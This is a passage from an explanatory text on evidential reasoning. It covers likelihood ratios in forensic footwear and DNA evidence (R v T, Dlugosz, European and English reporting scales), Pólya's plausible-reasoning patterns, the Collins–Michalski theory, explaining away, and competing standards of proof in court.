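| Feature | Share of other shoes that would match | Where the figure came from | Likelihood ratio |
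|---|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 1/5 | Shoes examined in the Service's laboratories | 5 |
| Size | 1/10 | A second database gave 3% for size 11, which he raised because the marks did not fix the size exactly | 10 |
| Wear | 1/2 | His own judgement | 2 |
| Damage | 1 | His own judgement | 1 |
| All four | 1/100 | Multiplication | 100 |

On the Service's scale for turning ratios into words, anything from 10 to 100 counted as "moderate support". According to Ryder, the calculation only confirmed an opinion he had formed mainly from experience. After the trial, Allan Jamieson of the Forensic Institute, a scientist working for the defence, found the formula among Ryder's working papers.

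The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in October 2010 and ordered a retrial, partly because it held that putting an opinion before a jury without disclosing the method behind it was "contrary to principles of open justice".

The court also objected to the data. The Service's database contained 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain bought about 42 million pairs of sports shoes a year. Nobody had measured the effects of fashion, counterfeiting, local supply or how long people keep their shoes. The Forensic Institute's *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011) quotes the court's conclusion that calculating probabilities for shoe marks generally "has no sound basis". The court accepted likelihood ratios for DNA, and possibly for other fields with firm statistics, but not elsewhere.

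The judges still allowed an examiner to say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and to go further if the size or pattern was unusual. Such an opinion had to rest on experience, not a formula, and the examiner had to tell the jury that it was subjective. The judges disliked the word "scientific" because it might suggest precision the field did not have. They left open how experts should use ratios if reliable statistics became available.

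### How the database changes the figure

Ryder had also given the jury sales figures at the trial. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole pattern between 1996 and 2006, and British shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in the previous seven years. The two periods don't match, and the figures left out counterfeits and one large retail chain, but they give a rough estimate that 1 pair in 380 had the pattern. With that estimate, the ratio for the pattern is about 380 instead of 5, and the overall ratio is about 7,600 instead of 100.

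The figures the jury heard made T's trainers look much rarer than the figures Ryder had used, and this discrepancy was another reason for allowing the appeal. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, think the laboratory database may well have been the better choice, because it contained the shoes of people suspected of crimes, and the shoes that most often leave marks at crime scenes are not the public's best sellers. The relevant question is how many of the other people who might have left this mark wore such shoes. This is the reference class problem again, and *How to assign a likelihood ratio in a footwear mark case* (Biedermann, Taroni and Champod, 2012) examines it in the light of the judgment.

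The size of the database mattered much less than the court supposed. If 20% of 8,122 randomly chosen shoes have a pattern, the true share is very probably between 19% and 21%, so the ratio is between about 4.8 and 5.2. Redmayne and colleagues note that pollsters make useful forecasts from about 1,000 voters. The court's better objection was that the sample might come from the wrong population, which collecting more shoes from the same source wouldn't fix.

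If Ryder had kept the 3% for size 11, the overall ratio would have been about 330 and he would have reported "moderately strong" support. The statistician James Curran, who signed a published protest against the ruling, explains in StatsChat's *The use of Bayes' Theorem in jeopardy in the United Kingdom?* (2011) that Ryder gave damage a ratio of 1 because it ruled out very few additional pairs. But according to Open University course material, the marks showed damage that T's trainers did not have. If so, the ratio for damage should have been below 1, and the overall ratio below 100.

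These alternatives range from under 100 to several thousand, a wide spread for a single piece of evidence. But the spread could be seen only because Ryder gave explicit factors. If he had offered only an impression from long experience, there would have been nothing to recalculate.

### What an expert can say without data

Many forensic scientists and statisticians feared that the judgment would discourage clear reasoning about evidence. Berger and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence evaluation*, discussed passages in it that they thought could harm forensic science. Morrison (2012), in *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court*, argued that the judges had confused a way of reasoning with a source of numbers. An expert can compare the probability of the evidence under two claims even without a database. Morrison nonetheless strongly prefers objective measurements and representative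 data.

Redmayne and colleagues focus on the court's preferred phrase, that a shoe "could have made" a mark. This leaves open that any number of other shoes could have made it too. They compare it to saying that the accused could be the person a witness saw running away, because both have two legs. Jurors are likely to assume that an expert wouldn't mention the match unless it meant something, and so give it too much weight.

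A jury convicted Barry George of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. Police had found a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. It emerged on appeal that the particle was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, so the particle was no evidence either way, though an expert could have truthfully said that it "could have come" from the gun.

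Redmayne and colleagues say that the court should have asked whether Ryder's data were good enough for his conclusion. A rough database might not justify "very strong support" but could justify "moderate support". This seems right, though the sales figures show that even a modest claim may depend on which rough database an expert picks.

Kaye raised a different difficulty in *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part II)* (2012). The court thought that Ryder knew too little to estimate a likelihood ratio, but it was willing to let an experienced examiner give an opinion on whether the shoe made the mark. An opinion on the source requires everything the ratio requires, plus a prior, so Kaye asks how someone who can't estimate the ratio could say anything useful about the source. Similarly, if the family can't say whether silence is more likely from a late builder than from a punctual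 one, it has no basis for concluding from the silence that he will be late.

A supporter of the court might answer that experience sometimes justifies a rough opinion but never a number, and that jurors trust numbers too readily. The mathematician Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, also sees serious problems in assigning actual numbers, and he thinks a Bayesian analysis of a whole criminal case isn't feasible. These are fair warnings about how to present an opinion, but to form one, an experienced examiner still has to consider how often other shoes would match.

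Later judgments relaxed the rule in practice. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (Kaye, 2012) discusses a 2011 appeal, R v South. Kaye reads the judgment as allowing an expert who avoids the word "scientific" to give the verbal equivalent of an uncertain ratio. The expert could even state the probability that a shoe made a mark, as long as it is a personal judgment based on experience and not on systematically collected data. Kaye dislikes this result because it gives experts a reason to ignore statistics.

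The Court of Appeal went further in *Dlugosz, R. v* (2013), which concerned three defendants and tiny DNA samples that each contained material from several people. Nearly all the components of each defendant's DNA profile appeared in the relevant mixture, but nobody could calculate how often that would happen by chance. The defendants argued that the jury should hear no opinion on the strength of the match without such a figure. The court disagreed, but it required the expert's report to describe the relevant experience in detail and the judge to make clear to the jury that the opinion had no statistical basis.

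In Dlugosz's own case, the prosecution's expert called a full match "rare" and the defence's expert called it "somewhat unusual". The judges took this as a sign that experienced scientists broadly agreed. But the defence expert had published simulations of ordinary three-person mixtures in which a person who had contributed nothing matched fully only about once in 6,500 times. Few people would call that "somewhat unusual". The simulations may not apply to such tiny samples, but the example shows how hard it is to judge the strength of a match from such vague phrases. In an earlier case, an expert who had called a full match "rare" could not say what she meant by it, and cross-examination almost completely undermined her opinion.

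### The European and English guidance

Official guidance now accepts likelihood ratios based on expert judgment, but guidelines differ on whether experts should attach numbers to them. The 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) calls for numbers. Experts should use published data where they can. Without such data they may rely on experience, but they must still express each probability as a number between 0 and 1, not as an undefined word such as "frequent" or "rare". They must record the basis for each number so that others can check it, and they should try other values to see how much the ratio changes. An expert who knows too little to assign a ratio is not allowed to assess the strength of the evidence.

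ENFSI also recommends that experts estimate the probabilities of the possible findings before they examine anything. Someone who has already seen a match may unconsciously adjust their expectations to fit it. The family could likewise agree, before it sends a message, on how it would interpret a reply or a week's silence.

In England and Wales, the official who sets standards for forensic work issued new guidance in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026). The Regulator prefers a calculated ratio, and ties the form of the answer to the quality of the data:

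- With a relevant, good and sufficiently large data set, the expert reports a number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more and to one if it is smaller.
- With structured data that are limited but open to inspection by another expert, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", together with a phrase from a standard scale.
- With no structured data, the expert may still judge the two probabilities from experience, but reports the result only in words. The report must say that the opinion rests solely on experience and is likely to differ from other experts' opinions. It must describe the experience that the expert recalls and set out the full verbal scale. If nobody has meaningfully tested the expert's judgement against known answers, the report must admit that too.

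Annex B of the guidance contains the standard scale. ENFSI's guideline has an example scale of its own.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's wording | The Regulator's wording |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 | No support at 1, weak support from 2 | No more probable, so no help |
| 3 to 10 | Weak support | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Much more probable |
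| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Very much more probable |
| Above 10,000 | Very strong support, then extremely strong support above a million | None given |

When data are limited, the scale translates a likelihood ratio into words, but when there are no data, the expert may report only the words. The Regulator forbids anyone to convert those words back into a number. However, the annex prints the phrases beside bands of ratios, so a juror who sees the whole table may still make that conversion. The Regulator also thinks a single observation is unlikely to have a ratio above 1,000 without a good, relevant data set, although several observations together might.

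It isn't clear how an expert should report Ryder's evidence today, because Ryder combined two databases with his own judgement of wear and damage. Annex B recommends reporting an order of magnitude when an expert combines judgement with limited data. Elsewhere in the guidance, the least precise method determines the form of the report, which would limit Ryder to words alone. Either way, he would have to disclose his reasoning.

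The lowest band of the English scale would mislead the family. Its standard phrase for a ratio of 2.5 is "no more probable", although the evidence is two and a half times as probable under one claim as under the other. The Regulator presumably doubts that anyone can tell 2.5 from 1 by rough judgement. But a ratio of 1.5 is enough to change the family's decision, and three independent clues, each with a ratio of 2.5, would have a combined ratio of nearly 16. Whether a ratio is big enough to matter depends on the prior and the decision threshold, which a verbal scale doesn't include.

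In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) weighed up verbal scales for their own institution. Many scientists are uneasy about giving numbers without hard data, and many listeners prefer words. But verbal terms such as "moderate" and "weak" can't be multiplied together, and people understand them in different ways. Marquis and colleagues advise experts not to use a verbal term on its own, and would drop the terms if experts and courts could handle the numbers.

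Experts can also test their judgement. *A response to Busey & Klutzke (2022)* (Morrison, 2022) recommends such testing for both judged and computed ratios. Suppose an examiner compares 200 marks with shoes, and the organiser knows that the shoe made the mark in exactly 100 cases. If the examiner says "moderate support" in 60 of those cases and in 3 of the other 100, the phrase has a measured ratio of 20, whatever number the examiner had in mind. The family could do something similar by asking the builder's six earlier customers whether he went quiet on them, though six answers would be only a rough check.

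A test of this kind cannot show that a coincidence is impossible, since a small risk could remain however many trials pass without one. Under the international forensic standard ISO 21043-4, examiners are to assess likelihood ratios, but they may still state that a claim is true if they judge that the evidence would be impossible otherwise. Kotsoglou and Biedermann point out in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* that this amounts to an infinite ratio. A firearms examiner could use it to tie a bullet to one gun and exclude every other gun in the world without having tested them. They argue that an examiner who does this also makes a decision that belongs to the jury.

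### Whose ratio is it?

If a likelihood ratio rests on one person's judgement, other people need a reason to adopt it. Under Bayes' rule, jurors should multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio, but an expert who reports a ratio of 100 seems to invite them to use the expert's figure instead. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) find no support for that substitution in Bayesian theory, which concerns one person's decisions. The expert's ratio depends on which scenarios the expert considered and how much weight the expert gave each, and a juror might have chosen differently. Lund and Iyer propose that experts show how much the ratio changes as the assumptions behind it become more or less restrictive, and demonstrate this with glass measurements and computer scores for fingerprints.

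Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), a group of forensic scientists and lawyers, replied in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* that nobody recommends the substitution. They agree that jurors must form their own ratios. An expert explains a figure, the other side's lawyers question it, and the jurors accept it, change it or reject it. The group also denies that any ratio has a "true value" that an expert's figure could miss, because a ratio describes what somebody knows. In their view, even a purely verbal opinion should come from asking how probable the evidence is under each claim.

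The two groups agree on more than their tone suggests. Gittelson and colleagues are right about the theory, but they are less convincing when they say that courts already routinely examine experts' assumptions. Jurors can form their own ratio only if the expert gives them its components. The jury that convicted T never heard about the four factors, so it could not replace Ryder's figure for wear with its own.

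The family can treat its sceptical relative in the same way. If it tells him only that the silence is "a bad sign", he can just agree or disagree. But if it says it imagined six of ten late builders going quiet, and two of ten punctual ones, he can object that busy builders on schedule often ignore their phones, and change the two to four. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and the decision becomes a toss-up for anyone who started at 50%.

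### Turning the ratio around

A ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as probable if T's trainers made the marks as if other shoes did. People easily take this to mean that T's trainers are 100 times as likely as other shoes to have made the marks. This mistake, called the *transposed conditional* or prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence, as people do when they misread the detection rate in breast screening.

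Suppose that, before hearing about the shoes, a juror thinks any of 10,000 people, including T, is equally likely to have left the marks. The odds on T are then 1 to 9,999, and multiplying by the ratio of 100 raises them to about 1 to 100. Counting people gives the same answer, because about 100 of the other 9,999 would have shoes that match as well as T's do. T is now much more likely than before to have left the marks, but he probably did not. In Kaye's example, the other evidence already gives a juror odds of 1 to 10, and the same ratio raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

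Lawyers and judges make the mistake too. According to Redmayne and colleagues, the Court of Appeal made it in its R v T judgment, although English courts had condemned it before. Marquis and colleagues describe an experiment in which lawyers compared several verbal scales and none noticed that one was illogical because it graded the claims instead of the evidence. The Regulator now wants reports to include a standard warning that strong support for a claim does not make the claim more likely than its rival. Marquis and colleagues suggest adding worked examples with several priors, so that readers can see how the same ratio changes each one.

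### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is safe only if each one measures what its piece of evidence adds to the others. Ryder took some care not to repeat information from earlier factors. His one half for wear was the share of trainers with similar wear among those that already matched in pattern and approximate size. In the breast screening example, the ratio for a biopsy recommendation was likewise conditional on the earlier flag. Without this step, multiplying ratios for related findings exaggerates their total strength, and the Regulator warns experts who combine results from different tests about such "double-counting".

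Suppose the family now phones the builder's office and nobody answers. A builder who is ignoring his messages is probably not picking up the office phone either, whether his jobs are late or not, so the family should ask how likely the unanswered phone is given the unanswered messages. If the answer is 90% for a late builder and 80% for a punctual one, the call has a ratio of only about 1.1. Multiplying this by the messages' ratio of three gives about 3.4, which raises the probability of a late kitchen from 75% after the messages alone to 77%. Considered alone, the unanswered phone might also deserve a ratio of three, but multiplying the two ratios as if the silences were independent would give nine and raise the 50% prior to 90%.

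## Drawing conclusions by qualitative patterns

When a builder stops answering, most people take his silence as a bad sign, become more suspicious, and perhaps book the flat. They don't estimate a likelihood ratio or state how much their suspicion has grown. Pólya studied this kind of reasoning in mathematics and everyday life and wrote down its recurring patterns. These patterns require only judgements such as "more credible" and "very improbable", and most of them follow from Bayes' rule.

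### Pólya's patterns

Pólya called the simplest one the "fundamental inductive pattern":

- A implies B.
- B is true.
- Therefore, A is more credible.

Jaynes uses the weather to illustrate reasoning from a consequence back to its premise. If it is going to rain by ten o'clock, the sky will cloud over before ten. Concluding from clouds at 9:45 that rain is coming would be a logical fallacy, but the clouds do make rain more plausible. The implication is logical rather than causal, since rain at ten cannot cause clouds at 9:45.

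Bayes' rule can be written as

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

If A implies B, then P(B | A) is 1, which leaves

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B)

A probability is never more than 1, so dividing by P(B) cannot make A less probable. The smaller P(B) is, the more the division raises the probability of A. This explains another of Pólya's patterns, that A becomes very much more credible if B was very improbable in itself and only a little more credible if B was quite probable.

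Suppose the chance of rain is 20% in two towns, and clouds always come before rain in both. In the first town, 80% of dry mornings are also cloudy, so clouds have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raise the chance of rain only to 24%. In the second town, only 5% of dry mornings are cloudy, so the ratio is 20 and the chance of rain rises to 83%. Someone who has lived in both towns would treat clouds as a stronger sign of rain in the second without calculating anything.

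The policeman who saw a masked man climb out of a jeweller's window used a weaker pattern, because being a thief does not imply climbing out of windows. It only makes it more plausible. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows what follows:

P(A | B) / P(A) = P(B | A) / P(B)

If learning A would double the probability of B, then learning B would double the probability of A. Jaynes concluded that evidence B can greatly raise the probability of A only if B was very unlikely given the background information. The man's behaviour is such strong evidence of guilt because policemen hardly ever see innocent people behave like that.

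The formula has a limiting case that Pólya's wording does not cover. The Bayesian Spectacles post *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives the example of trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam, which run every 15 minutes on Mondays. If they are running every 15 minutes today, the pattern makes it more credible that today is Monday. But if they run every 15 minutes on every day of the week, P(B) is 1 and the trains are no evidence about the day. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, who wrote the post, find it hard to believe that Pólya missed this. They guess that he may have thought the problem never arises in mathematics, because a conjecture there does not have consequences that would have held anyway. Outside mathematics such consequences are common, and people are easily impressed by them. For example, a horoscope that predicts a disagreement at work some time this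 month will usually come true whether or not astrology works.

Two more patterns concern claims that turn out to be false:

| Premises | Conclusion | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B cannot both be true; B is false | A is more credible | P(A) / (1 − P(B)) |
| B implies A; B is false | A is less credible | (P(A) − P(B)) / (1 − P(B)) |

The pattern in the upper row applies when a detective has four equally likely suspects and one produces an alibi, which raises the probability of each of the others from 25% to 33%. The lower row describes losing one possible reason for a belief. If a driver thinks a road is 50% likely to be closed, and 20% likely to be flooded and therefore closed, learning that there is no flood lowers the chance of a closure to 37.5%.

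Pólya also held that a new consequence counts for more if it is very different from those already checked. For example, Euler's formula for solids with flat faces says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. The formula holds for a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and for prisms with triangular or pentagonal ends. Checking another prism would add almost nothing, because after a few successes we would expect the next prism to fit even if the formula failed for other solids. An icosahedron, with 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 triangular faces, is a harder test. In Bayesian terms, the strength of the new evidence depends on how probable the result would be if A were false, given the earlier results. The formula does fail for some solids, such as a square picture frame with a square cross-section, which has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16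 faces, giving 0.

Arguments from analogy are harder to derive. Pólya's pattern is that if A is analogous to B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. Bayes' rule supports this only if the two claims have something in common that would make both true. Suppose a chain has a shop in each of two towns. There is a 10% chance that the whole chain is failing, which would close both shops, and otherwise each has an independent 10% chance of closing. Each shop's chance of closing is then 19%. If one closes, the chance that the other will close rises to 57%, because the closure makes it much more likely that the chain is failing. But if the first shop closed because it burnt down, its closure is no evidence that the other will close. The shops are equally alike in both cases, so how alike two things look doesn't determine how strong an analogy is.

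Rough judgements of this kind are sometimes enough to make a decision. Before anyone had proved that it is impossible to square the circle, the French Academy of Sciences refused to read the many papers by people who said they had done it. Henri Poincaré defended the Academy, and Corfield puts his defence in Bayesian terms. The chance that an unknown author's proof is correct equals the chance that the circle can be squared, multiplied by the chance that, if so, this author has managed it. Everyone at the Academy thought both chances were very small, so they could refuse to read the papers without putting a number on either.

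### Collins and Michalski's theory

Pólya mostly examined his own reasoning, while the psychologist Allan Collins collected other people's answers to everyday questions about the world and sorted the inferences they made. He and the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski turned the results into a theory. *Toward a Formal Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning* (Collins and Michalski, 1981) described four basic relations between things, which generated 64 kinds of one-step inference. They published a fuller "core theory" in 1989.

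Burstein and Collins (1991), in *Extending a Model of Human Plausible Reasoning*, give the example of someone who believes that daffodils and roses grow in England. That person can use each relation in two ways, by changing the place or the flower.

| Relation | Changing the place | Changing the flower |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | They grow in Europe | Temperate flowers in general grow in England |
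| Specialising | They grow in Surrey | Yellow roses grow in England |
| Similarity | They grow in Holland | Peonies grow in England |
| Dissimilarity | They don't grow in Java | Bougainvillea doesn't grow in England |

None of these conclusions is certain. How confident a person should be depends on several ratings, which the theory calls parameters:

- *Typicality* is how representative a member is of its group. The more typical England's climate is of Europe, the safer it is to generalise from England to Europe.
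- *Similarity* is how alike two things are in the respect that matters. Ducks are like geese in their habitat but not in the length of their necks.
- *Frequency* is how common a feature is within a group, such as how much of England has daffodils.
- *Dominance* is how much of the whole a part makes up. Surrey is a small part of England, so it is a less certain place to find daffodils than southern England as a whole.

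Another parameter, *conditional likelihood*, rates how strongly one thing depends on another, such as flowers on climate. It has a separate value for each direction, because a mild climate might be stronger evidence about the flowers than the flowers are about the climate. *Multiplicity* is the number of answers a question can have. England has many kinds of flower, so peonies may well grow there even if roses do. A country usually has only one capital, so learning that one city is the capital makes it unlikely that another city is too.

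Dave Raggett, of the World Wide Web Consortium, has built a demonstration program based on this theory. To find out whether daffodils grow in England, it first checks whether it already has the answer. If not, it looks for indirect evidence for and against the claim. It may find that temperate flowers grow in England and that daffodils are temperate flowers. It may also find that daffodils grow in the Netherlands, which is similar to England in its flowers. The program then uses the parameters to calculate a certainty score for each inference.

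The argument from temperate flowers is weaker than it looks, because the same reasoning would imply that every temperate flower grows in England, including those that grow wild only in Chile. The argument from the Netherlands is better, and a person can test it. If someone can name ten flowers that are common in the Netherlands and knows that nine of them also grow in England, those ten flowers form a small reference class, and the similarity is good enough to trust for daffodils.

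Raggett prefers this approach over Bayesian inference because he thinks statistical methods are "often impractical given difficulties in obtaining the required statistics". This is an unconvincing reason to reject Bayes' rule, because people can use judgement to estimate the probabilities it requires, as forensic scientists insisted after R v T. Raggett's parameters need estimating too. Rating the frequency of flight among birds as high means roughly estimating the probability that a bird can fly.

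His argument about the amount of work is stronger. As Jaynes notes, a complete probability model of four true-or-false claims needs a probability for each of 16 combinations. For 20 claims, there are more than a million combinations. Jaynes adds that most problems need only a few of these probabilities. People also save much effort by knowing which things affect which and ignoring the rest. Still, nobody could write down probabilities for everything they know about plants and weather, whereas anyone can say that Holland's climate is much like England's.

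### Five scientists and a table of countries

Burstein and Collins tested the theory on new evidence. Their colleague Michelle Baker gave five scientists, none of them geographers, a table of twelve places, with columns for climate, rainfall, rivers, water supply, soil and so on. Many cells were empty, and the scientists filled them in while thinking aloud, in sessions of 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers then compared the transcripts with the theory.

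Most of the inferences were of kinds the theory already contained, but some were new. One scientist had to guess Italy's rainfall. A Mediterranean climate suggested little rain, and mountains suggested more. Italy's moderate water supply suggested a fair amount of rain, but then he noticed that Italy has rivers. Egypt also has a moderate water supply despite getting almost no rain, because it has a river. He decided that Italy's water might come from its rivers too and settled on "light" rainfall.

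He then used both countries to reason about Louisiana. Places with a river and little rain had a moderate water supply, and Louisiana's was abundant, so he inferred that Louisiana must have at least moderate rainfall. The original theory could not represent "at least", so the researchers added it. They also noticed that people trade precision for certainty. Someone might be very sure that Louisiana's rainfall is at least moderate, less sure that it is heavy, and even less sure that it is between 40 and 60 inches a year.

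This is good evidence that people reason in these ways, though it comes from only five people, and the researchers who classified the inferences had an interest in the theory. Michalski's group also set out to validate the theory in experiments with people, and the Machine Learning and Inference Laboratory's *Cognitive Models of Plausible Reasoning* lists a 1990 study of its structure by Boehm-Davis, Dontas and Michalski. But describing how people reason doesn't show that their reasoning leads to the right answers. The scientist's guess of "light" rainfall for Italy was poor, since Italy averages more than 800 millimetres a year, more than London. The scientist had reasoned sensibly, but from a table that recorded whether a country had a river and not how much water was in it.

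### Chains of likely steps

In deductive logic, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, however long the chain. This can fail when any of the steps is only likely. Emus are birds, and birds typically fly, but emus don't. Even if 90% of A's are B's and 90% of B's are C's, it is possible that no A is a C, because the A's that are B's may all be among the 10% of B's that are not C's, and the other A's may not be C's either.

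Buntine shows that a chain is safe when its second step holds for the cases the first step picks out. To conclude that emus typically fly, we would need to know that birds *that are emus* typically fly, which is false. Knowing that birds in general typically fly isn't enough. When the second step does hold for those cases, the errors at worst add up. If each step is wrong no more than 5% of the time, the conclusion is wrong no more than 10% of the time.

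A chain of inferences becomes less reliable as it gets longer, even when each step is likely. If each of seven steps has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all of them are right is 48%. Someone who only labeled each step "likely" could not tell from the labels that the whole argument was more likely than not to contain a mistake. Buntine gives the extreme case of a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket is almost certain to lose, but it would be absurd to conclude that they will all lose. He therefore recommends tracking error numerically even in a rough method, since the arithmetic is easy.

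Other chains fail because their steps hold for different reasons. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives an example in *Introduction to Probabilities Graphs and Causal Models*. My neighbour's roof gets wet whenever mine does, and if I hose my roof, it will get wet. Together, these rules wrongly imply that hosing my roof will wet my neighbour's. The first rule holds only because rain normally wets both roofs, and the hose wets mine without any rain.

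Pearl (1987) traced many such mistakes to a confusion between rules that predict and rules that explain. "Fire is typically accompanied by smoke" lets us predict an effect from its cause, while "Smoke suggests fire" lets us infer a likely cause from its effect. The mistake is to predict an effect from one cause and then treat the prediction as evidence for another cause. Suppose children who can read are usually over seven. If we hear Joe recite Shakespeare, we may conclude that he can read and is probably over seven. If we know only that his father is an English professor, we may still expect Joe to read, but this is no reason to think he is older, because his father's profession already accounts for the reading.

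The direction of an effect can be passed along a chain more safely than a likelihood can. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013) describes networks in which each link carries only a plus or a minus sign. A plus from rain to wet paths means that rain makes wet paths more probable, whatever else is true. If wet paths in turn make falls more probable, and rain affects falls only through the paths, then rain makes falls more probable. A plus followed by a minus gives a minus. Wellman accepts that such conclusions are much weaker than those of a full calculation, but they can be enough to rule out an obviously inferior plan. When two routes give opposite signs, the signs alone don't determine the overall effect. For example, mountains make rain more likely in Italy and the Mediterranean climate makes it less likely, so deciding whether Italy is wet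 or dry requires judging how strong each effect is.

### When a second explanation cancels the first

Suppose it rained last night with probability 0.2, and the garden sprinkler ran, independently, with probability 0.1. The grass is wet if either happened and dry otherwise. The probability that it is dry is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so the probability that it is wet is 0.28. Rain implies wet grass, so by Pólya's formula seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

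Now a neighbour mentions that the sprinkler was on. The grass would have been wet with or without rain, so wet grass is no longer evidence of rain. The probability of rain goes back to 0.2, even though the sprinkler had no effect on the weather. This pattern is called *explaining away*. The scientist who noticed Italy's rivers used it when he stopped treating the water supply as a sign of rain.

According to Corfield, Pearl thought that Pólya's fundamental pattern went wrong here. Wet grass is a consequence of rain, yet someone who sees wet grass and a running sprinkler has no reason to think it rained. The formula is sound, but it applies only if B is *all* that the person has learned. Corfield's arithmetical example makes the same point. Any number divisible by four is even, so learning that an unknown number is even makes it more likely to be divisible by four. Learning that the number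 is either 2 or 6 also tells us that it is even, but rules out divisibility by four. People who apply the patterns one fact at a time must therefore revisit earlier conclusions whenever they learn something new. This is easy to forget, and someone who inferred rain from the wet grass may still believe it rained after hearing about the sprinkler.

Confirming one cause can instead make another *more* credible. Wellman and Henrion (1993) examined when it should in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. Imagine a gate with two latches, each independently left undone on 20% of days. The gate swings open on 90% of days when both are undone and on 10% of other days. If you find it open, the probability that the left latch was undone rises from 20% to 39%. If you then see that the right latch was undone, it rises again, to 69%, because the gate rarely opens unless both latches are undone.

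Wellman and Henrion distinguished the cases by comparing two products. The first is the probability of the effect with both causes present times its probability with neither. The second is its probability with only one cause times its probability with only the other. If the second product is larger, one cause explains the other away, and if the first is larger, each supports the other. For the lawn the products are 1 × 0 and 1 × 1, so the sprinkler explains away the rain. For the gate they are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.1, so the latches support each other. People can often tell without numbers whether causes are each sufficient, and so explain each other away, or need each other's help, and so support each other.

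### Comparing whole explanations in court

Rain and the sprinkler are rival explanations of one fact, but jurors have to compare rival explanations of a whole body of evidence. In an American civil trial, the claimant usually has to prove the case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers often take to mean a probability above 50%.

This reading leads to the *conjunction problem*. Suppose a claimant must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. The jurors think each element is 60% likely, and the two are independent. Each element passes the test, so the claimant should win, but the probability that both are true is only 36%.

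The American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo regard this as one of several signs that courts don't work with probability thresholds. On their *relative plausibility* account, jurors compare the two sides' explanations. They consider how much of the evidence each explanation covers, whether it is consistent, and how well it fits what they know about the world. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, the jury should convict only if there is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that includes innocence.

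A probabilist can also compare stories. Edward Cheng, another American legal scholar, proposed in 2013 that jurors compare the probabilities of the two sides' stories. In the example, the claimant's story, that the driver was careless and caused the injury, has a probability of 36%. The alternatives are that the driver was careful but caused the injury (24%), was careless but did not cause it (24%), or was careful and did not cause it (16%). The claimant's story is more probable than any one of these, so the conjunction problem disappears. The problem is therefore a good reason to compare stories, but not to prefer plausibility to probability.

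In either version, comparing stories lets the claimant win even though there is a 64% chance that at least one part of the claim is false. Allen and Pardo reply that a defendant may offer several explanations at once. The driver's lawyer can argue that the driver was careful or, if not, that the injury had another cause. Together these alternatives have a probability of 64%, so the driver should win. But the verdict then depends on whether the lawyer thought of combining them, which seems a poor way to decide who was in the right.

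Critics such as Dale Nance also ask what plausibility is, if not probability. One worry is that it rewards storytelling. Adding a motive or a vivid detail can make a story more convincing but never more probable, because the longer story is true only if the shorter one is. In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie showed that the order of evidence can strongly affect verdicts. Mock jurors in a murder case all heard the same evidence. When the prosecution's evidence came in the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict, compared with 31% when the arrangements were swapped.

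This experiment supports Allen and Pardo's view of how jurors think, since jurors who added up probabilities would not care so much about the order. It also shows why someone might not want jurors to think that way. Probabilists can at least derive a standard of proof from how bad each kind of mistake is. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the decision threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Nobody can derive a similar standard for how implausible a story of innocence has to be before jurors convict. But few jurors could tell whether their credence was 85% or 95%, while most could say whether they had heard a believable innocent explanation. Asking them whether they have heard one may be the best available way to get near the threshold.

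### Extra credit for good explanations

*Inference to the best explanation* means accepting a claim because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. Philosophers agree that explanations matter in some way, but they disagree about whether a good explanation deserves more credence than Bayes' rule already gives it.

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave two arguments against inference to the best explanation. One is that the best explanation on our list may be the best of a bad lot. If nobody has thought of the sprinkler, rain is the best explanation of the wet grass only because the list is short. We would need some reason to believe that the true explanation is on the list before we compare the explanations. This is a fair objection to *accepting* the best explanation, and it applies to jurors and Bayesians too. Bayesians can only give probabilities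 to the possibilities they have listed, though they can set aside some credence for "something else".

Van Fraassen's other argument is that giving an explanation extra probability exposes a person to certain loss. It relies on David Lewis's earlier argument for Bayesian updating, and the silent builder illustrates it. A man thinks a late finish is 50% likely, and that 60% of late builders and 20% of punctual ones would go quiet. He therefore thinks the builder is 40% likely to go quiet, and if that happens, Bayes' rule gives a 75% probability of a late finish. But he plans to raise this to 80% because lateness explains the silence so well.

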